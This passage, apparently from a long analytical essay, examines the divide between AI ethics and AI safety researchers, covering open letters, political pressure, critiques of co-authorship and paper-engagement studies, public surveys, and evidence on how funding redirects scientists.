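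Many signatories held opinions that the public argument left out. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power, colonial exploitation and the environment, all familiar subjects in AI ethics.

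The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter and wanted to deal with dangers already present. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but signed because the letter could have public impact. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to notice. Benjamin Rosman said he agreed with the letter on average.

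The signatories who answered may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations, so the proportions could differ among all signatories. Even so, their signatures were poor evidence of which camp they belonged to. Signing gave them no way to state reservations, and Struckman and Kupiec found that the public had put most signatories into one generic group of supporters.

### How a signature becomes a signal

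A weak clue about someone's allegiance can become a strong one once people act on it. Suppose 100 researchers worry mainly about catastrophe and 100 mainly about present harms. If 70 of the first group and 20 of the second sign a letter, someone who assumes every signatory belongs to the first group will be right about 70 of the 90, or 78%.

Now suppose the 20 get tired of colleagues misreading them, and only five of them sign the next letter. The same assumption is now right 93% of the time (70 of 75), though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Signing also becomes riskier for the remaining five, because observers have more reason to infer a signer's side from the signature. The numbers are invented, but the process requires only that people care what their colleagues think.

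In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the next letter, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A commenter on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* who had also signed the pause letter thought a short, simple statement made it easier for safety advocates to build a broad coalition. The commenter was glad to see the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang on the list.

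Ethics researchers had at least as much reason not to sign this statement. The pause letter had asked the leading companies to stop, whereas this statement asked nothing specific of them and their chief executives signed it. Many ethics researchers already suspected that talk of extinction served those companies. As Bristow and colleagues explain, such talk advertises the technology's power, attracts investors and recruits, and can steer regulation away from copyright, surveillance and pay. Readers of the list couldn't tell whether a researcher had declined because she thought extinction unlikely, or because she thought it quite likely but distrusted the other signatories.

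In a July 2023 essay, part of which OODA Loop reproduced, Bender called talk of a "schism" between the two camps ahistorical. The word implies that they were once a single group. She also contrasted fears "inspired by fantasies" with research on actual harm. Anyone who accepted this description could not present work as a bridge between two legitimate fields.

That October, the Future of Life Institute published a different kind of letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* describes it as a call for three American policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats". A researcher between the two camps could sign it without seeming to rank one kind of harm above the other, but it became much less famous than the institute's earlier letter.

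### The false-binary essay

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas published their essay in December 2023 and revised it the following September. In the first version, they described the dispute over the pause letter as a sign of a "nascent, identity-based conflict". They set out each camp's stereotype and grievances, then argued that the stereotypes fit few real people.

In their account, the camps do differ, most of all over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally think it will eventually be possible to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. That disagreement affects how urgent the problem seems, how much money it deserves, and whether people who raise it appear sincere. But researchers also disagree about open-source models, whether companies hold too much power, and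 how much control society has over technology. A researcher's position on one of these questions doesn't determine their position on the others.

Conversational habits also widened the divide. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* gives anecdotes of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. The researchers may have considered this normal, but the people they questioned felt interrogated.

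The essay's acknowledgements and references contain some of its best evidence of social pressure. Its three writers thanked people who identified with ethics, safety, both or neither, but named none of them "due to the sensitivity of the topic", and withheld some references for the same reason. If helping with a conciliatory essay was too sensitive to admit in public, openly working with the other side probably seemed riskier. However, the writers themselves chose to be cautious, and no one has shown that the helpers would have suffered if named.

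Some critics objected to the project itself, rejecting the suggestion that there was value on "both sides". That objection would be reasonable if the TESCREAL argument were correct. Bristow and colleagues thought such critics were a minority and that many people would accept cooperation on certain conditions. For example, some ethics researchers wanted safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

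### Washington turns on both vocabularies

A group hostile to both camps had already appeared. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics* reports that in October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto attacking "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as parts of one demoralisation campaign. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a safety researcher jokes that ethics people mistake safety people for accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, while accelerationists mistake safety people for ethicists.

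This hostility entered US government policy in 2025. That March, the US standards agency NIST reportedly sent new instructions to researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. The instructions removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

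In July President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order's main example of a harmful ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. Federal agencies were also cancelling grants for research on subjects such as misinformation. Safety advocates came under attack too. In October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would benefit it.

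The old argument between ethics and safety now takes up only half of the map that Justen draws:

| Group | Main concerns | Position in the White House |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Catastrophe, and increasingly job loss and concentrated corporate power | None, and a frequent target |
| Ethics and bias, or "Bluesky AI" | Bias, exploited workers, copyright, energy and water use | None, and a frequent target |
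| Tech Right | Faster AI development and less regulation | The strongest group |
| MAGA base | Big Tech's power, jobs, children, family and religion | Some influence |

In April 2023, by contrast, ITPro Today had sorted the field into safety researchers, AGI believers, "doomers" and ethicists. All four groups were in or around the technology industry, and none was associated with a political party.

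### A common opponent

In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to penalise states that regulated AI. The Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon opposed the plan, and so did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. When supporters tried again in November through a defence bill, more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters of protest and the attempt failed. In December Trump bypassed Congress and ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

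State laws protect things that both camps care about, so ethics and safety groups had good reason to defend them together. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which demands AI that is both safe and fair, suggests that some cooperation has lasted. But to block a bill, a coalition's members only need to agree that it is bad. They don't have to read one another's research, and a senator who votes to protect state AI laws may also support the order against "woke AI".

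Safety advocates could also adapt to federal pressure more easily than researchers on racial bias. They could relabel much of their work as security, or argue, as Justen reports some did, that regulation builds trust and helps America compete with China. Researchers on racial bias could not relabel their work as easily, because the administration objected to the subject as well as the wording. A researcher who worked on both and wanted federal money therefore had a new reason to emphasize her safety work.

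Some safety groups have taken up present harms with new partners. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, the best-known organiser of the pause letter, on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Ethics researchers have long asked for attention to people whom existing products hurt, but few of them would choose DeSantis as an ally. The two camps can therefore come to address the same problems without working together.

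Culture also still divides the two camps, and joint letters would not change that. Justen describes the typical safety advocate as someone who likes technology and enjoys riding in driverless taxis, whereas the Bluesky AI crowd detests AI products.

### How many people were quarrelling

The simplest reply to the political explanation is that very few researchers took part in the conflict. The same names recur in the press coverage, with Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and Torres on one side and Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute on the other. Signing a letter takes a minute, and even the signers often disagreed with it. Bristow and colleagues think traditional and social media exaggerated the conflict. Their own list of grievances has the same weakness because, as they explain in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)*, it draws heavily on news articles, blogs and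 social media posts. The share of research papers that attack the other field is a better measure of hostility than the number of angry posts.

The agreement about risks in Bo and colleagues' survey also supports the reply, though people strongly loyal to a camp may have avoided the joint conference where the team recruited participants.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Most researchers may have ignored the quarrel because it had nothing to do with their work. Others may have kept quiet because each wrongly believed that their colleagues supported the camp's loudest members. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it would allow a dozen prominent people to influence hundreds who privately disagreed. To distinguish these explanations, someone could survey researchers anonymously on whether they would write a paper with a member of the other camp, and whether they think their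 colleagues would approve.

The dates are a bigger problem for the political explanation. FAccT, the Alignment Forum and the main donors' programmes all existed by the end of 2018, more than four years before the pause letter. Researchers who started then chose their advisers and venues before most of these public fights began. But a student who started in 2023 could have learned which camp she was supposed to dislike before reading much of either camp's research.

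## How separate the two communities are, as measured

Two studies have measured how far apart the communities are. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether papers in one field discuss the other, and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged. The separation is real, but both numbers make it look larger than it is.

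### How a paper gets its label

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept every paper that matched at least one.

In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keyword search caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The researchers therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the remaining 11,831 papers and discard those whose main subject was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 91% of them and the other with 94%.

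The model filtered the papers, but keywords determined each paper's camp. A paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched, divided by all its keyword matches. Papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety (2,874), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and the rest as mixed (609, or 9.5%).

This is a crude way to identify a community. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a study of racial bias in hiring software could count as mixed because it validated its results. The ethics list includes "hate speech", so a linguist who builds a hate-speech detector could count as an ethics researcher even if they had never read a FAccT paper. A third of the collection came from language-processing conferences, more than from FAccT and AIES together.

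Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, using the keywords in all their papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) were mixed.

Half the researchers in this divided field count as being on both sides, partly because one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed. If each author had drawn two papers at random from the collection, about 41% would have got two pure papers of the same kind, and the other 59% would be mixed. Many authors wrote more than two papers, which would raise the mixed share expected by chance even further. Researchers therefore keep to one side more than chance would predict, though far from completely.

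### Four collaborations in five

Homophily is the share of ties, here co-authorships, that join people of the same group. Read alone, the 83.1% figure can make the two groups look more separate than they are, because random pairing also produces many ties within groups. Of the 2,236 pure authors (leaving out mixed authors), 55.1% are in safety and 44.9% in ethics. If they were paired at random, both would come from safety about 30% of the time (0.551²) and both from ethics about 20% of the time (0.449²), so about 50.5% of ties would join people of the same group.

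The 83.1% figure is still high compared with that baseline. By chance, 49.5% of all ties would be between the groups, but 16.9% were, about a third as many.

But the mixed authors can't really be left out. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because its keywords would count towards both of them and make at least one of them mixed. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100% homophily by definition. The ties between the groups must involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain which group they put those authors in.

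In the paper, 73.5% of the ties that involve a safety researcher are with another safety researcher, and 68.2% of the ties that involve an ethics researcher are with another ethics researcher. For every 100 ties between the groups, those percentages imply about 277 ties within safety (277 of 377 is 73.5%) and 214 within ethics (214 of 314 is 68.2%). That makes 491 of 591 ties within a group, or 83.1%. The figures are consistent only if everyone in the network was assigned to safety or ethics, with no third group of mixed authors. Apparently the mixed authors, who make up half the network, were assigned by some unstated rule. If so, many of the people whom the paper describes as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" in fact worked on both.

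The result remains despite the missing rule. In the same illustration, safety researchers make up 55% of the ends of ties, so random pairing would again give a homophily of about 51%.

A subtler problem is that co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together. Suppose two people write a safety paper together, then each writes two more papers, with a coin toss deciding whether each paper is on safety or ethics. If the majority of a person's papers decides the label, each has a 3 in 4 chance of being labeled safety. They will share a label 62.5% of the time (¾² + ¼²), although neither has any preference. Big teams make this worse, because a paper with 22 authors can create 231 co-author ties.

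Roytburg and Miller also built a network that avoids this circularity. It links two papers if they share an author, and labels each paper from its own text. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance. People who write one safety paper do tend to write more, but nearly three in ten links between papers cross between the two sides. The researchers think the lower figure reflects a few authors who connect the two literatures while most of their colleagues stay apart. That may be partly right, but the circular labels would also produce a gap between the two networks.

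Co-authorship within each community at a rate above chance is weak evidence of a schism, since people who study speech recognition also write mostly with each other. It is hard to say whether 83.1% is unusual without the same measurement for another pair of neighbouring fields, such as privacy and fairness.

### The people in the middle

The claim that a few people hold the two communities together is based on the shortest paths between researchers linked by coauthorship. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have never written together but have both written with the same professor, the shortest path between them has two steps and passes through the professor. Roytburg and Miller found that the top 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract of the conference proceedings version refers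 to 5% of papers, but the table counts authors.) They concluded that exchange between the fields was fragile and depended on a small elite.

To test this, they used two null models, which are randomised versions of a network that show what a measurement would be by chance. One keeps every collaboration but shuffles the labels among authors, so the labels no longer mark real camps. The other keeps each author's number of ties but changes whom they connect.

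| Share of safety–ethics paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 5% are still on 86.4% of the paths, only 1.7 percentage points less than with the real camps. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. An arbitrary split, such as by the first letter of authors' surnames, could also show the same professors connecting the two halves.

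Rewiring the ties makes a bigger difference, 11 points for the top 5%, so real collaborations are more centralised than each person's number of co-authors alone would make them. Laboratories would have this effect in almost any science, since students write with their own professor and the professors write with each other. We can therefore learn little from it about ethics and safety.

The evidence for fragility has a similar problem. Roytburg and Miller report that the share of paths through the top 1% collapses to 0.0% after the 100 best-connected authors are removed. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so removing 100 probably removes all of them, and the share also falls to 0.0% in both null models. Roytburg and Miller add that connectivity falls much faster than in the null models. For the top 5%, however, their table shows a smaller fall in the real network (37 points after 200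 removals) than with shuffled labels (39) or rewired ties (59).

A different result supports their concern better. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1% to 89.7%, so these authors account for a disproportionate share of the ties between camps. They also tend to have the most papers, and so the most opportunities to form such ties. Still, if a few dozen senior researchers retired or lost interest in the other camp, their students could lose an important connection to it.

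### Distance between researchers

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors a given number of steps could connect.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise that 16.9% of mixed pairs connect within five steps, because shuffled labels would give 21.5%. But only 15.0% of ethics pairs connect within five steps, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher within that distance than a randomly chosen colleague in ethics. Treating the 16.9% as evidence of a deep divide between the communities would therefore imply an even deeper one within AI ethics.

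A simpler reading is that safety authors form a fairly tight network and ethics authors a loose one, with pairs made up of one author from each group falling in between. The ethics network may be looser partly because AI ethics draws on law, philosophy and the social sciences, where people more often write alone or in small groups.

The 21.5% benchmark is probably too high as well. Shuffling labels among the pure authors alone would give about 18.6%, the weighted average of the three five-step figures. The shuffle seems to have also moved labels onto mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more connections. The divide might then account for a shortfall closer to two points than five.

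The three-step figures are more consistent with a divide, since pairs from different camps connect least often. By seven steps, the gap between these pairs and the average for same-camp pairs is one point and no longer significant. The camps are much less separate in the wider network than among researchers' close connections.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Researchers can debate each other productively in print for years without co-authoring a paper, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers contain. Their sample of 3,555 papers includes the FAccT and AIES proceedings for ethics and, for safety, papers from an earlier review and from a list of laboratories and individual researchers. They assigned each paper to a field by its source, regardless of its vocabulary.

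Each paper received a score from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high and lower scores as low, so the two scales together give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
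|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

A coexistence paper uses ideas from both fields but avoids their disagreements. In one, researchers had members of the public deliberate about how a language model should behave, but hardly discussed the main concerns of AI safety. A bridging paper addresses the disagreement and looks for common ground, for instance by arguing that the split between near-term and long-term risks causes needless conflict. A confrontational paper aims mainly to discredit the other side. One from the ethics side called worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns".

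The public quarrels of 2023 hardly appear in these papers. Only 32 of the papers are confrontational, and about 26 of those are from the ethics side. An ethics paper is more than four times as likely as a safety paper to attack the other field, but both kinds of attack are rare. Reviewers and editors may remove some of the hostility that researchers express elsewhere, so the count is better evidence about the literature than about what researchers think of one another.

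Most papers in both fields don't mention the other field at all (75% in ethics and 60% in safety). Another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers mention it but still count as disengaged, usually because the reference is only in passing. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, which suggests that safety researchers aren't simply unaware of ethics research.

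The word "disengagement" makes this silence seem more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a "deliberate refusal to engage", but the score can't detect a refusal. A paper on a faster way to find errors in a neural network that doesn't mention either community falls into the same category as one whose author despises the other camp. The researchers describe the disengaged papers as mostly narrow technical or empirical work.

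Shared subject matter doesn't count as engagement either. Under the scoring instructions, an ethics paper on training from human feedback scores 1 unless it addresses safety researchers' positions. A study of whose preferences reward models encode could be work that both communities need and still add to the 95.4%. As with co-authorship, a comparison with other pairs of fields would help, since most papers on computer vision presumably don't discuss the priorities of robotics as a field.

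### How reliable the scores are

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored the papers and had the full text of all but 19. The researchers then scored for themselves all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 that it had classed as disengaged.

The researchers measured agreement between their scores and the model's with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. Where the scores differed, the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found them persuasive. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are less independent, because persuasive reasons from the model could raise them even when the model is wrong. The final count in the rare modes was 163.

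The check was also thin for the disengaged category, which contains most of the papers (about 3,370). A sample of 100 could easily miss a 2% error rate, which would mean about 67 misplaced papers, enough to raise the total for the rare modes by 40%. The main finding would hold, because the share of disengaged papers would fall only to about 93.5%. The differences among the rare modes are less certain, because they depend on a few dozen papers each.

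### Where the papers overlap

Papers that engage with the other field tend to argue about values and governance. Reward modelling, for example, appears in 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones, but only 10% of disengaged ones.

About a fifth of disengaged papers deal with making models robust against errors and attacks, but none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers do. About half of those 91 papers raise discrimination as a risk, and fewer offer a method for reducing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that most of these last differences could be due to chance. The pattern still suggests that people who build technical tools have few published examples of how to combine the fields, even though the tools overlap. For example, researchers in both fields use autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and reconstruct it. Ethics researchers look for bias in the compressed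 version, while safety researchers look for concepts that people can interpret.

Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grouped the arguments in the 163 papers into 15 themes. None of the themes was significantly more common in one field than the other. The most common theme, that claims about safety need better evidence, appeared in about three-quarters of the papers from each field. Papers from both fields questioned whether tests measure what their designers think they do. Ethics papers objected that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and a safety paper warned that a probe, a tool for reading a model's internal states, might detect the word "not" when researchers think it detects truthfulness.

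Other themes included the limits of technical safeguards, where the fields' aims can conflict. For example, methods that reduce toxic language can make a model more biased against marginalised groups. Only six papers discussed whether many AI systems that are each safe alone could be dangerous together. Nobody independently checked the model's coding of these themes, and with so few papers a statistical test could miss even fairly large differences between the fields. The themes are more useful as a list of possible joint projects than as proof that the fields agree.

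The two literatures as a whole may also be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted titles and abstracts into numerical representations of their meaning and found that the two fields' papers had become more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to the ethics average. They caution that the spread of AI writing tools could account for some of this. If the change is real, safety researchers have been taking up ethics subjects faster than they have been discussing ethics researchers' views.

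### What the counts leave out

Neither study includes posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so a safety researcher who posts there but never submits to a conference is missing from the co-authorship network. Including these researchers would probably make the communities look further apart, unless many of them talk to ethics researchers without co-authoring papers with them.

A count of papers also misses conversations, advice and meetings, as well as goodwill between the two communities. One person Bo and colleagues interviewed said that in the two communities "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and that the difficulty was finding the right people to talk to. Another thought the attempts to bring the fields together at the 2026 IASEAI conference had been superficial.

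People who left are also missing from the data. Roytburg and Miller required at least two papers, which excluded 16,126 of their 20,690 authors. Many were probably students who had just started or specialists in something else, but some may have tried to work between the communities and given up. Suppose a field has 40 safety specialists, 40 ethics specialists and 20 boundary researchers, and half the boundary researchers leave. Their share falls from 20% to 11%, so the field looks more divided even though nobody who stayed has changed.

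Neither dataset records who paid for the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding and politics may be the main causes of open confrontation, and leave the question to others. Roytburg and Miller go further and attribute the divide to separate conferences, funding streams and university departments. They recommend joint conference tracks with reviewers from both sides. That may be good advice, but their co-authorship network can't show what caused the divide. It shows the same missing tie whether two researchers failed to get a joint grant, had a joint paper rejected, or found each other's questions dull.

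Another limitation is that the co-authorship data begin in 2020, when both communities already had their own donors and venues, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Roytburg and Miller counted 510 relevant papers in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, but they combined all the years into one network, which doesn't distinguish newcomers who started on one side from older researchers who moved there. To tell them apart, someone would have to follow individual authors from year to year and check, for example, whether a researcher's first safety grant came before or after her last paper with a colleague in ethics.

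## Whether incentives moved researchers or researchers chose by conviction

According to the conviction explanation, researchers disagreed about AI first and then looked for donors, venues and colleagues who agreed with them. On this view, if every AI researcher in 2018 had received a guaranteed salary and been able to publish anywhere, most would still have formed the same two groups.

Researchers in the two camps had at least three things to disagree about. One was which harms matter most. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe will find it hard to spend a career studying hiring software, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see no reason to neglect people whom software already harms.

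Researchers also disagreed about evidence. Ethics researchers can usually start from a documented case, such as a court's use of COMPAS, while safety researchers often have to draw conclusions about systems that nobody has built from theory or from experiments on today's models. A researcher who distrusts that kind of inference won't accept its conclusions just because a foundation funds the work.

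They also disagreed about remedies, such as whether to retrain a biased reward model or let the people it affects decide whether anyone should use it.

Beliefs about AI come in clusters. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Those who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can switch off a system that misbehaves and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.27 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while safety researchers averaged 1.57. A difference this large could have led many researchers into separate camps even without the influence of grants.

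The survey only weakly supports the conviction explanation, though. It had no separate category for ethics researchers. The safety group's averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven safety researchers rated the statements, and most of the group came from one fellowship. The least worried experts also knew the least about safety concepts. Learning the arguments may change people's minds, or it may be that only people who already worry bother to learn them.

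A researcher may also choose a problem simply because she can see how to study it. According to *Brainrot* (2026), companies and academics study some AI risks more than others for reasons that include regulation, corporate incentives and how easily people can identify a threat. It leaves the effect of each reason to future research.

Conviction best explains the choices of specialists. Someone who is sure that one problem matters far more needs a large incentive to work on the other, but someone who finds them about equally important may need almost none. Conviction could therefore explain why there are two communities, and incentives could explain which one people without a strong preference joined.

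### Whether preventing harm already includes ethics

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the two communities largely share an aim. They compare three definitions of AI safety:

- research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems
- research on catastrophic harm from future AI systems
- research that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are

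One argument for the definition based on preventing harm is that it explains why typical safety research belongs together. Work on robustness, human feedback and interpretability mostly uses existing models, and much of it applies regardless of the type of harm. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what its training data contained. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work, long central to the field, on whether AI systems would seek power.

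They also argue, on practical grounds, that a community that ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent should prevent more harm than one that rules some projects out in advance.

On this definition, much research on bias, privacy and misinformation is already AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that it should appear at the same venues as research on catastrophe, that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should consider proposals that don't mention catastrophe. They also observe that two papers can report similar experiments while only one describes them as relevant to future systems. They think researchers who add that description usually already define safety as preventing catastrophe. A funder who requires the description therefore selects researchers who already hold that view, or rewards others for relabelling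 their work.

People who share a definition can still have different priorities, however. Suppose two donors want to prevent as much harm as possible. They consider a possible disaster that would kill a billion people, and a safety project that would reduce the chance of it by a thousandth of its current value. One donor puts that chance at 10% and expects the project to save 100,000 lives (0.1 × 0.001 × 1 billion). The other puts it at one in a million and expects the project to save one life, so would prevent more harm by paying for an audit that stops a city from wrongly cutting off 5,000 people's benefits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that catastrophic risks should get priority if work on them prevents the most harm, but suspect that it doesn't.

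Some ethics research also falls outside their definition, because it concerns power, legitimacy or justice for people who have already suffered harm. If an algorithm correctly refuses a woman's claim, she may have lost nothing she was entitled to, but she might still deserve an explanation or a say in who writes the rules. Researchers who care mainly about such questions have a different aim from safety researchers, and would probably have worked separately from them even without any pressure.

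A researcher who studies bias as a kind of harm works on the boundary between the two camps, and that work alone gives her no reason to choose one. If she did choose, either she had a firm view about the probability of catastrophe or something else pushed her.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Many ethics researchers had another principled reason to avoid safety work, which was their belief that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten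 real news items in the style of the New York Times to make them differ more in content than in tone.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, it also raised their ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points.

The only hint of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

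A participant in an introductory AI safety course ran a much smaller survey, of 82 people. Some answered questions about AI safety first, and others about AI bias first. Thinking about one subject did not lower concern about the other on any measure, including support for research funding. People who started with safety were somewhat more supportive of policies against bias (a coefficient of 0.23). People more concerned about one subject also tended to be more concerned about the other, though the correlation was only 0.28. With about 40 people in each group, if the groups were equal, the survey could easily have missed a moderate drop in concern.

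Talk of extinction may not hold people's attention enough to crowd out other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children mobilised them most and those about existential risk least.

None of these studies tested donors, legislators or researchers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open whether such talk affects funding and regulators' attention. That is harder to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT may have increased investment in AI, which then led to more worry about extinction. If so, the talk of extinction didn't cause the hype that critics blame on it.

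Ethics donors didn't immediately lose interest. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation made new grants of $1.1 million to DAIR and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League.

The experiments suggest only that public concerns don't compete the way two proposals do when they go to the same donor with a fixed budget. They also can't show how many researchers believed that one concern distracts from the other. An ethics researcher who wrongly believed this in 2023 would still have had a sincere reason to turn down a safety project.

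### How much money it takes to redirect a scientist

If researchers chose their camp mainly by conviction, it should take a lot of money to move them. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it would take to make a scientist move a given distance from her previous work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared these topics with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied.

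According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists mostly applied for funding when the topic was close to their existing work, and the amount of money mattered much less. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers put the price of a 30% change in direction at roughly $4 million, far more than the NIH's common grants provide. The exact price is uncertain. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives an extra $1 million a year for a small change, while the published abstract gives no figure.

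Winning a grant moved scientists somewhat toward the funder's topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. Myers compared NIH applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted.

If AI researchers are like these scientists, donors mostly selected people rather than getting them to change topics. But AI researchers can probably switch topics more easily. Many of the scientists in the study had laboratories and years of specialised training, whereas a doctoral student in AI can often go from measuring bias to measuring deception with the same models and much of the same code.

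Myers also knew of no grant that paid scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus. AI safety has had something close to that for individuals. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving paid for career transitions until September 2026, when BlueDot Impact took over the programme. A few months' salary might be enough to get a student to switch focus, even if a professor would want millions.

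Recognition can also move researchers. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) compares 11,539 topics associated with prizes with similar topics. The prizewinning topics began to grow unusually fast in the first year after the prize. The 2,853 that had NIH funding received the same amount before and after, so money doesn't explain their growth. If AI researchers respond to recognition in this way, a best-paper award could redirect a researcher even when a grant would not.

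Joanna Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008) comes closest to separating relabelling from conversion. In 2003 Republican members of Congress and a conservative lobbying group attacked NIH grants for research on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use. The NIH defended the grants, and nobody lost funding. In 2006 Kempner surveyed the 162 lead researchers, and 82 replied:

- 51% had removed potentially controversial words from later applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."
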